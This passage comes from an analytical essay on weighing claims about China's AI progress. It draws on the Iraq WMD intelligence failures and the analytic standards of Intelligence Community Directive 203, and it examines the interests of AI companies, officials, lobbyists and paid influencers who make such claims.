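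Chip counts would be even less likely to expose a single secret run. By Epoch AI's central estimates, 77,000 H100s would be about 4 per cent of the computing power China had at the end of 2025, which is much less than the uncertainty about smuggled chips. Experiments could increase the project's total compute fivefold, but the same chips could do all of it in about 15 months. This also weakens the argument of Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, who told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. Chip counts are more useful for testing claims about a vast national programme, which would have to take chips from companies that would notice losing them.

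A secret AI programme could have a small staff. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, while Moonshot AI had roughly 300 when it released K3. But few people have experience of training frontier models, and their colleagues would probably notice if several of them left their jobs and stopped publishing. Flyorov used this kind of evidence, but it is weaker for AI because companies often stop publishing to keep their methods from competitors. Leaks might reveal more, since even a few hundred people find it hard to keep a secret for long.

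A sudden improvement in a company's products could also suggest a hidden model, because a developer can use a strong private model to write code and train weaker public ones. But such improvements usually have other possible explanations. K3 was better than many people expected, but talented staff, rented chips and distillation from American models could all have contributed. From outside, a public model trained on answers from a secret Chinese model might look much like one trained on answers from an American model. A wave of sophisticated cyberattacks would also be ambiguous, since human researchers can already find many of the software flaws that models like Mythos find.

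A company's next release is better evidence of what it was hiding. Chinese AI companies compete for customers and investors, and a model they keep private earns them little. If one of them had built a model better than the best American ones by June 2026, it would have had strong reasons to release it, or a version of it, within months, but K3 was not that good. This reasoning doesn't work for a military laboratory, which has no customers to win and may have good reasons to keep its best model secret for years.

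Analysts can test how reliable these traces are by looking for them in the United States, where companies eventually announce many of their private models. They could check, for example, whether data on power, chips, hiring and products showed any sign of Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it in April 2026. If the data showed no sign of it, finding nothing in China would be only weak evidence that no similar model exists there.

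## Tracing a claim to its sources and keeping dissent in view

Most people who repeat a claim about a rival's weapons or AI have read only a summary, often of another summary, and have never seen the evidence. Doubts can disappear each time someone shortens the text. Tracing a claim means working back through these summaries to the original source, noting where the wording changed and who disagreed.

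The errors over Iraq are unusually well documented. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no biological weapons, no substantial chemical stocks and no sign of an attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991.

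Two inquiries later compared the estimate with the evidence behind it. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and the WMD Commission, a presidential commission, published its findings on Iraq in a *Case Study* in 2005.

### The surprise of 1991

The agencies had once made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, partly because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. They had also underestimated its biological weapons, thinking Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 Iraq began to admit that it had made more than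 30,000 litres.

By 2002 analysts feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991" and were determined not to let Iraq fool them again. The WMD Commission found that they had begun to demand proof that Iraq did not have banned weapons. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed the weapons.

The underestimate was a good reason to be less certain about what Iraq was hiding, but a much weaker reason to assume it was hiding weapons in 2002, after years of inspections, bombing and sanctions.

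### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized en route. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind of uranium needed for a bomb, and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed. The Energy Department, which has the government's main experts on nuclear technology, thought the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets.

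| Evidence | Case for centrifuges | Case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A strong alloy that would suit centrifuges | Fourteen countries had made rockets from it, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it did too |
| Size | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | Identical to Iraq's own 81-millimetre rocket; too narrow and thick-walled for a good centrifuge |
| Precision | Stricter than rockets need | Looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges; inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision |
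| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

Everyone agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but tests at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory suggested that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 or more, which was more than any country secretly developing a bomb had ever run.

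The CIA was more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges because specialists at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center thought they were a poor choice for rockets. But the specialists did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. Iraq had probably copied an Italian rocket, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency declined in September 2002 because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

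When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. By then almost nothing Iraq said or did could have counted against the centrifuge theory. Team B had reasoned similarly about Soviet submarine detection.

The rocket theory also had a weakness. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets, which made its demand for such precise ones look odd. The group attributed the inconsistency mainly to bureaucracy and engineers' fear of their superiors, and still concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

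### How the estimate handled dissent

The agencies recorded the main objections to the nuclear judgment. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research wrote that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. It accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and added other reasons, including the huge number of tubes Iraq wanted and how little Iraq did to hide the purchases. As in the missile gap, the dissenters were closer to the truth than the majority.

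The phrase "most agencies believe" made the majority look stronger than it was. Two of the agencies that sided with the CIA on the tubes each specialised in one kind of evidence, intercepted communications for one and satellite imagery for the other. The Senate Intelligence Committee points out that the four agencies that weighed all kinds of evidence were split two to two. Counting agencies also gave the Energy Department's nuclear experts no more weight than anyone else.

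The Energy Department weakened its dissent over the tubes by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and reports, which the State Department's analysts called "highly dubious", that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The agencies agreed on the conclusion but rejected one another's reasons for it. When a text reports a consensus, it helps to check whether its members rely on the same evidence.

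Haste made such problems harder to catch. An estimate usually takes months, but the agencies wrote this one in about three weeks because senators wanted it before they voted on war. They skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced the estimate told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". Several analysts said more time would have improved the wording but not changed their main conclusions.

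### The mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 reports from him. It did not try to check whether he was reliable, because it considered that the analysts' job.

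Official wording became more confident, although the agencies still depended almost entirely on him:

| Date | Document or speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Intelligence report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced biological agents; "We cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
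| September 2002 | George Tenet, director of the CIA, to senators | "we know Iraq has developed a redundant capability" |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | "Baghdad has mobile facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW agents" |

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council.

The agencies attributed the claim to multiple sources. Three other people had described mobile facilities, but each had provided only one report. The Pentagon had declared one a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, so analysts went on using it. Another took back his story after the invasion. The agencies also called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have thought it meant that he was trustworthy.

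In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite pictures also showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories used, but analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

That autumn an official from the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", assuming that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. Nobody told Powell, even though he was trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, who does not remember the warning.

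The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, after travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq at times when he claimed to have been at a weapons site.

A checker who finds several reports of the same thing should therefore ask how many people saw it for themselves. The commission warns that foreign services can also share reports without naming the source, which can make reports from one informant appear to confirm each other.

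### Layering

The Senate committee uses "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. The estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons is a clear example:

1. Satellite pictures showed a type of tanker truck that analysts associated with chemical weapons.
2. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical weapons between depots.
3. They inferred from the movements that Iraq had resumed production, and that it had added much of a stockpile of up to 500 tonnes in the past year.

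After the war, imagery analysts decided the trucks had probably been doing routine work with conventional weapons. Even the increase in activity may have been an illusion. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and analysts did not realise how many more pictures they were getting.

Analysts can also drop their doubts about one subject because of reports about another. One senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons, until Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

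Simple arithmetic shows how quickly doubt builds up. If an argument has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 per cent

The steps in an argument are often not independent. If five steps, each 80 per cent likely, all depend on the same informant, they may be right or wrong together, and the chance that all are right could be as high as 80 per cent. But the five steps would then amount to only one piece of evidence. A conclusion can also be true even when the argument for it fails. If the steps were independent and the conclusion had a 10 per cent chance of being true when the argument failed, its overall probability would be about 39 per cent.

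Claims about Chinese AI can have as many layers. If someone argues from a report of missing Nvidia chips that a Chinese company will soon match the best American model, the argument holds only if the chips were diverted, they reached China, that company got them, it used them for training, and the training produced a model that good. Each step may be likely even though all five together are unlikely.

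### What the public version left out

Most Americans could read only a White Paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), published the same month as the secret estimate. The White House had asked for it in May, before senators requested the estimate, and officials later tried to make the two texts match. The Senate committee compared them:

| Subject | Secret estimate | White Paper |
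|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it |
| Chemical stockpile | "we have little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some and could deliver them in several ways | Iraq has some and could use them "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
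| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; Air Force intelligence thinks reconnaissance more likely | "most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department disagrees that they are for centrifuges | "some" specialists disagree |
| Nuclear programme | Includes the State Department's dissent | Leaves it out |

Omitting those words made opinions look like facts, and readers could not tell that the dissenters on drones and tubes were the government's leading specialists. Officials argued that the heading "key judgments" showed that everything below it was an assessment. But the agencies had used words such as "probably" and "could" in a 1998 paper on the same subject.

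They also told the committee that they did not name dissenting agencies in public because a foreign government might learn which cover stories sounded believable. This was a weak reason in the case of the tubes, because Iraq could already read in the White Paper that some American specialists thought they were for conventional weapons. Naming the Energy Department would have revealed little more.

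At least one change made the threat look less serious. In the secret text, most agencies called Iraq's tube purchases "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme, while the White Paper called the tubes only "of significant concern". Some of the worst overstatements were in both versions, including the unqualified claim that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Two CIA analysts later told the committee that this sentence should have begun with "we judge" or "we assess".

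Even readers of the secret text could miss some of the doubts. The agencies admitted on page 13 that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War, but by then they had twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding it.

US officials released the key judgments of the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in July 2003, four months after the invasion, and a censored copy of the full estimate in June 2004, according to the National Security Archive (2004). The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the words missing from the public White Paper. Anyone can make the same comparison when a government or company publishes both a full report and a summary.

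### Whether political pressure changed the analysis

Neither inquiry found evidence that analysts had changed their judgments under political pressure. Vice President Dick Cheney visited the CIA five to eight times from September 2001 to February 2003, but analysts who met him described his questions as attempts to understand their reasoning.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the change between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The biological judgments fit this theory poorly, because they began to harden in 2000, before President Bush took office. Analysts also had new evidence on the nuclear programme from early 2001, though they misread it.

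However, the inquiries' finding depends heavily on interviews, and analysts have reason to deny that they gave in to pressure. Some people complained informally to a CIA review team that officials' repeated questions were a form of pressure, though the team concluded that nobody had changed a judgment. People can also adjust to what their superiors want without receiving an order. An Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

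What analysts wrote is also separate from how politicians used it. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that officials played down the dissents about the tubes. When the Senate committee published its 2004 report, it had not yet examined whether the intelligence supported officials' public statements.

### Directives 203 and 206

The agencies now have written rules meant to prevent such mistakes. The main ones are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The rules date from 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community. The amended text also requires yearly training for analysts.

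Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of politics and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards for how analysts work:

| Standard | How the 2002 estimate compares |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Hid how much depended on Curveball |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Stated that Iraq "has" weapons |
| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments | Treated the belief that Iraq was hiding weapons almost as evidence |
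| Analyse alternatives | Did not consider that Iraq might have disarmed |
| Be relevant to the reader and address implications | Answered questions from senators about to vote on war |
| Argue clearly and logically | Combined incompatible reasons for the nuclear judgment |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | Moved from "could have" biological weapons to "has", largely on one man's word |
| Make accurate judgments | Was wrong about most of Iraq's weapons, but right that its missiles exceeded the permitted range |
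| Use visual information where it helps | Had no bearing on the main errors |

Analysts should tell readers what affects a source's reliability, including the source's access to the information, possible motives and whether anyone has checked the source. Directive 203 cites Directive 206 for the sourcing requirements, which date from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a companion standard for public and commercially available information, which most claims about AI rely on. Analysts are also strongly encouraged to include a short statement of which sources matter most. Powell would have learned from such a statement in 2002 that the case for mobile laboratories depended on one man whom no American had been allowed to question.

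**Probability words.** Each permitted term has a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges make layering easier to see. If an argument has five independent steps and each is "likely", the chance that all five are right is between 5 and 33 per cent, which is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" by the directive's definitions.

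Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, not how likely the event is. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Someone who has only heard from a stranger that the coin is biased may think heads likely, but with low confidence. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

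Analysts should identify other plausible explanations and say what evidence would make each more or less likely. For Iraq's aluminum tubes, this would have meant finding out the dimensions of the country's rockets before ruling rockets out.

When a judgment differs from the last published one, analysts should explain what new information or reasoning changed it. They should also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

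Under the standard on accuracy, analysts should not avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An estimate that Iraq might or might not have weapons would have been safe but useless. Such rules may or may not make forecasts more accurate, but they do make errors easier to find.

### Applying the rules to claims about AI

American agencies publish some of their views on Chinese AI in the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report to Congress. Readers can check it against some of the standards. They can see whether it uses the probability words, and they can compare it with the previous year's edition to see whether it gives a reason for any changed judgment. But they often can't judge the sources, which may be secret. They also can't tell whether every agency agreed, because the public text may leave out dissents, as the White Paper did.

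The directives bind only intelligence agencies, but anyone can use them as a checklist. Alexandr Wang's remark in January 2025 that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s" is a useful test:

- **Sourcing:** Wang gave no evidence, so listeners could not tell whether the number came from Dylan Patel's guess about Hopper chips.
- **Uncertainty:** "My understanding is" signals some doubt, but not how much.
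- **Alternatives:** Wang did not mention that many of the chips might be models made for legal sale in China.
- **Assumptions:** Wang's explanation that export controls kept DeepSeek quiet might have been true, but it also meant that the company's silence could not count against the claim, much as Iraq's denials could not count against the centrifuge theory.

A version closer to the standards would have read, "One outside analyst guesses that DeepSeek has at least 50,000 Hopper chips. We don't know how many are H100s, and some may be models that were legal to sell in China. Purchase or shipping records could settle this."

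## Finding out who gains from a claim

When Alexandr Wang told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips, his company was selling training data to DeepSeek's American rivals. He stood to gain if Americans became alarmed about Chinese AI. That does not make his number wrong, but a listener should ask for more evidence when a speaker has a stake in a claim, because the speaker may make it whether or not it is true.

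Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is within three months of the American frontier. A disinterested expert would say so 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the expert should raise the listener's estimate to about 77 per cent. A lobbyist would say it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 70 per cent of the time if it were false. Hearing it from the lobbyist should raise the estimate only to

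(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70) ≈ 37 per cent

The discount applies to the lobbyist's word, not to any evidence offered with it. If the lobbyist publishes a test that anyone can rerun, the result counts as much as it would from anyone else, though a reader might still ask which other tests the lobbyist ran and didn't publish.

Readers can easily slip from doubting a speaker to dismissing the claim. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, briefly does this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding doubts that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books, is the right company to complain about distillation. Ding may be right, but Anthropic's treatment of authors has no bearing on whether Chinese laboratories copy from Claude.

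### What each claimant says and wants

OpenAI set out its case in March 2025, when its head of global affairs answered a White House request for ideas for an AI plan with 15 pages of proposals (Lehane, 2025). Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter chip controls. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, defended the same position at a conference in July 2026 (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

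Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell chips to China. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) collects his earlier remarks, and ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) covers his December 2026 statement to Congress.

Among officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, and MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) quotes his statement. David Sacks gave two verdicts on Kimi K3 about a week apart. Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026) reported the first, and *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported the second. The Chinese state's newspapers include China Daily and People's Daily, whose website published *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026).

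| Claimant | Claim about China | Policy sought | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | The American lead is "not wide and is narrowing" | Relief from state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted works; export controls | DeepSeek's R1 model |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Six to nine months behind; 12 to 18 without distillation | Tighter chip controls; action against distillation | An average across models; the accounts it has shut down |
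| Nvidia, 2025–26 | "Nanoseconds behind"; will build better chips if it cannot buy American ones | Permission to sell chips; fewer state AI rules | China's many researchers and open models; its energy subsidies |
| Howard Lutnick, September 2025 | DeepSeek is "trailing far behind" | Avoiding reliance on foreign AI | CAISI's tests |
| David Sacks, July 2026 | K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"; a week later, America is still ahead | Light regulation, both times | K3's early results; then government cyber tests and American companies' revenue |
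| China Daily, October 2026 | The gap is "around 3 percent" | None stated | Bloomberg Intelligence; usage figures; Chinese experts |
| People's Daily Online, June 2026 | Americans hype a Chinese threat | More dialogue between the two countries | American press reports and official documents |

A large threat helps OpenAI's requests, much as it helped the Air Force's budget during the missile gap. Lehane lists American state laws among China's strategic advantages, because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He counts 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. He also warns that if Chinese developers can use any data and American ones lose the right to train on copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over". At the time, newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over whether it had that right.

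Part of the copyright argument is sound, since Chinese developers probably will train on whatever they can get. But Lehane doesn't estimate how much worse a model would be without the disputed works or what licensing them would cost. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the race would be over or American models would just cost more.

Other companies used DeepSeek's success to support different requests. The Decoder reported that, in the same consultation, Anthropic asked the government to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, while Google concentrated on copyright. DeepSeek's progress was real, but it did not show which of these policies the government should choose.

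A company can also have conflicting interests. OpenAI's lobbying benefits if Chinese models look strong, but its sales suffer. Lehane served both interests by treating R1 as a sign of how close the competition had become while calling its reasoning "at best on par" with several American models.

Lutnick had reason to prefer a small threat, because American leadership reflects well on the administration. He credited the evaluation to President Trump's AI plan and said that "American AI dominates". CAISI tested the models, but "dominates" is his description of the results, not a measurement. In the same announcement, NIST warned that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide. An official can therefore use one report to argue both that the government is winning and that the danger is growing.

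Chinese state media also say both that China is close behind the United States in AI and that the United States exaggerates the threat from China. China Daily reported that the gap was shrinking and quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who put China two to three months behind. People's Daily Online called American intelligence agencies "hysterical" for describing China as the United States' most capable competitor in AI, and accused the United States of "threat inflation". Both claims can be true, since a country can be strong without being dangerous. But the first helps sell Chinese models, and the second supports the case against American restrictions.

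The 3 per cent figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, an American company, so the use of percentages is a bigger weakness than the newspaper that repeated it. Zhang's figure is harder to defend because China Daily gives no evidence for it and Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out.

Sometimes a publisher discloses its own interest. Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The next sentence disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. The estimate was still too strong for K3, but readers knew that the newspaper's owner had made one of the models being praised.

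### Build American AI and its influencers

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with backers including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is another major funder. By October 2025 the committee had announced raising $100 million.

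That month Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) revealed an offshoot called Build American AI, which planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. Its main aim was to have the federal government regulate AI instead of the states. Build American AI is a nonprofit, so, unlike the super PAC, it does not have to name its donors.

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was behind a campaign to pay social media influencers, first to praise American AI and then to warn about China's. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the themes. People's Daily Online, citing WIRED, reports that the fee was about $5,000 for a TikTok video and that some influencers did not disclose who was behind the posts. The Chinese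 newspaper has an obvious reason to publicise the campaign, and it adds loaded words such as "smearing". A careful reader would check the fee and the missing disclosures in WIRED before repeating them.

In one sample script, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI. The speaker worries that if China succeeds, it could get personal data from the speaker's children and take American jobs. China is trying to lead in AI, but the danger to children's data depends much more on which apps they use than on which country has the best model. A popular Chinese app could collect their data even if Chinese AI were years behind. The script leaves out state regulation, the issue the nonprofit was set up to influence.

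Leading the Future's network also adapts its messages to the voters it is targeting. Before a Republican primary in Texas, its affiliate American Mission promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would support technology investment to "defeat China". The ad never mentioned AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Think Big, the network's affiliate for Democrats, ran an ad in Utah praising Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". The two ads contradict each other on Trump's movement, not on China, but a group that chooses its views on Trump to suit its audience may choose its warnings about China the same way.

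Supporters of chip sales have had similar help. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, some of which praised Nvidia's sales to China. Most did not disclose any payment. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, found that the links in their posts went through a tracking address apparently used only by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. One post was labeled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI.

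The links are good evidence that Urban Legend was involved, but they don't show who hired it, and Dowdell did not establish that Nvidia had paid. Model Republic has its own point of view, since it is connected to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies. Its evidence is still easier to trust than an anonymous tip because other people can follow the same links.

### Eric Schmidt's commission

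Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on how the United States should respond to the technology. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had run Google and still owned billions of dollars in shares of its parent company. The other 14 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which sell cloud computing to the government.

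In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. It asked Congress to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also proposed a national service to give researchers computing power, which cloud companies could expect to help supply.

CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. It found no sign that he had broken any rules, and his spokeswoman said he had followed them all. Walter Shaub, a former head of the US government's ethics office, nevertheless called the investments a conflict of interest.

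Both could be right, because the rules are narrow. Part-time government advisers normally report their finances in confidence, so the public could not see what Schmidt owned. The criminal law on conflicts of interest bars officials from working on matters that affect their own holdings, but it mainly covers specific decisions, such as contracts or rules for a particular industry. Advice on broad national policy usually falls outside it.

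The commission also met in private at first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. A federal judge ruled in 2019 that the commission had to answer requests for its records, and in 2020 that it had to open its meetings.

The best defence of the commission is that in 2018 few people outside the large technology companies understood what the most advanced AI could do. A panel without people from those companies would have had fewer conflicts of interest but known less. Some of the commission's advice is also hard to explain by self-interest, such as its call to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In 2025 Schmidt co-wrote a paper opposing a Manhattan Project for AGI, although AI companies would probably have received much of the project's funding.

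This justifies appointing Schmidt, but not keeping his investments secret. If the commission had published its members' holdings, readers could have checked its recommendations against them, and the commission would have kept the same expertise. The warning about China has held up fairly well so far, since Chinese models are now months behind American ones. But readers in 2021 had to judge the warning without knowing how much the commission's chairman might gain if Congress believed it.

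Schmidt later funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, headed by the commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. In October 2026 Bajraktari and Jake Sullivan warned that the American lead was narrowing. As a private organisation, the project does not have to open its meetings or release its records.

### Whether talk of a race is a way to block regulation

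Critics of the AI industry argue that companies talk about a race with China to avoid regulation. The race argument justifies blocking a rule only if four things are true: China is close behind, the rule would slow American companies, the delay would be long enough for them to lose their lead, and losing it would be worse than the harm the rule prevents. People who make the argument usually offer evidence for the first and assume the other three.

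The reactions to Kimi K3 support the critics. Within a day of its release, Sacks blamed the threat of American regulation and the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, questioned why American companies were spending about a trillion dollars when Chinese ones spent so much less. K3's release provided no new information about any of these policies.

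About a week later, Sacks wrote that the panic over K3 had to stop because American models were still ahead, and further ahead if one counted models still in the laboratory. He concluded that Trump's light regulation was working. British and American cyber tests had produced new evidence in the meantime, so he had some reason to revise his view of K3, but he drew the same policy conclusion from both assessments.

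The reply to the critics is that people who gain from a claim can still be right, and that the competition is real. Chhabra's estimate of a six-to-nine-month American lead fits Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023, although K3, released the next day, was somewhat closer to the American models. His claim that the lead could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models deserves less trust, because outsiders have no good way to measure how much distillation helped those companies.

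Chhabra worked on technology policy in the Biden White House when it was tightening chip controls, so he did not need Anthropic's pay to favour the controls. But people also like to defend their past work, so his record is better evidence that he believes what he says than that he is right.

Talk of a race can also serve people who want more safety rules. Anthropic argues that governments will hesitate to regulate if China is level with the United States, and that a long American lead would make safety measures easier to adopt. But Anthropic would also benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

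Ding also thinks Anthropic's urgency is convenient. In January 2025 its chief executive expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, while the 2026 paper describes the world in 2028. Ding mocks this as a deadline that is always two years away. The two dates conflict less than they seem to, because the paper's forecast is for such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which would include arrival in 2027.

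Ding has a better objection to the idea that the leader in AI will quickly gain military and economic power. Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies, including electricity, and found that such effects took decades. If AI follows the same pattern, a few months' lead is worth less, and the risk that export controls will help China build its own chip industry matters more. Ding accepts that AI could spread faster if it speeds up its own development, but one reader complained that Ding's essay barely considers this. Ding also has a position to defend, because Ding wrote a book on how slowly technologies spread.

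Ding says that many people qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to. The lack of public criticism from experts is therefore weak evidence that they agree with the paper.

### What disclosure rules cover and miss

Several American laws help readers to find out who is behind a claim, but each has large gaps.

| Rule | What the public can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
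| Lobbying Disclosure Act | Quarterly reports on clients, lobbyists, subjects, spending, and the agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted | What the lobbyists said; advertising to the public; replies to published consultations, such as OpenAI's |
| Campaign finance law | A super PAC's donors and spending | The original donor, if the money came through a nonprofit |
| Tax rules for political nonprofits | A yearly return with total spending and the best-paid contractors | The donors; a return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027 |
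| Federal Advisory Committee Act | Meetings and papers of outside panels, which must be "fairly balanced" | Members' investments; panels that advise the CIA, as Team B did |
| House rules for witnesses | Federal and foreign-government money connected with the subject of a hearing | Money from companies; hearings in the Senate |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act | Who works in the United States for foreign interests, including China Daily's distributor | American interests; people who repeat the message without pay |

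None of these rules clearly covers paid influencers. The Federal Trade Commission requires people to disclose payment for promoting a product, but its rules concern commercial advertising and are hard to apply to an opinion about China.

No federal law requires think tanks to publish a list of donors. In 2025, the Quincy Institute examined 50 leading American foreign-policy think tanks and found that more than a third disclosed nothing about who funded them. Many others name their donors but give only a range for the size of each gift. Readers can learn from these lists that a chip company or AI laboratory supports a think tank, but not whether it paid for a particular report.

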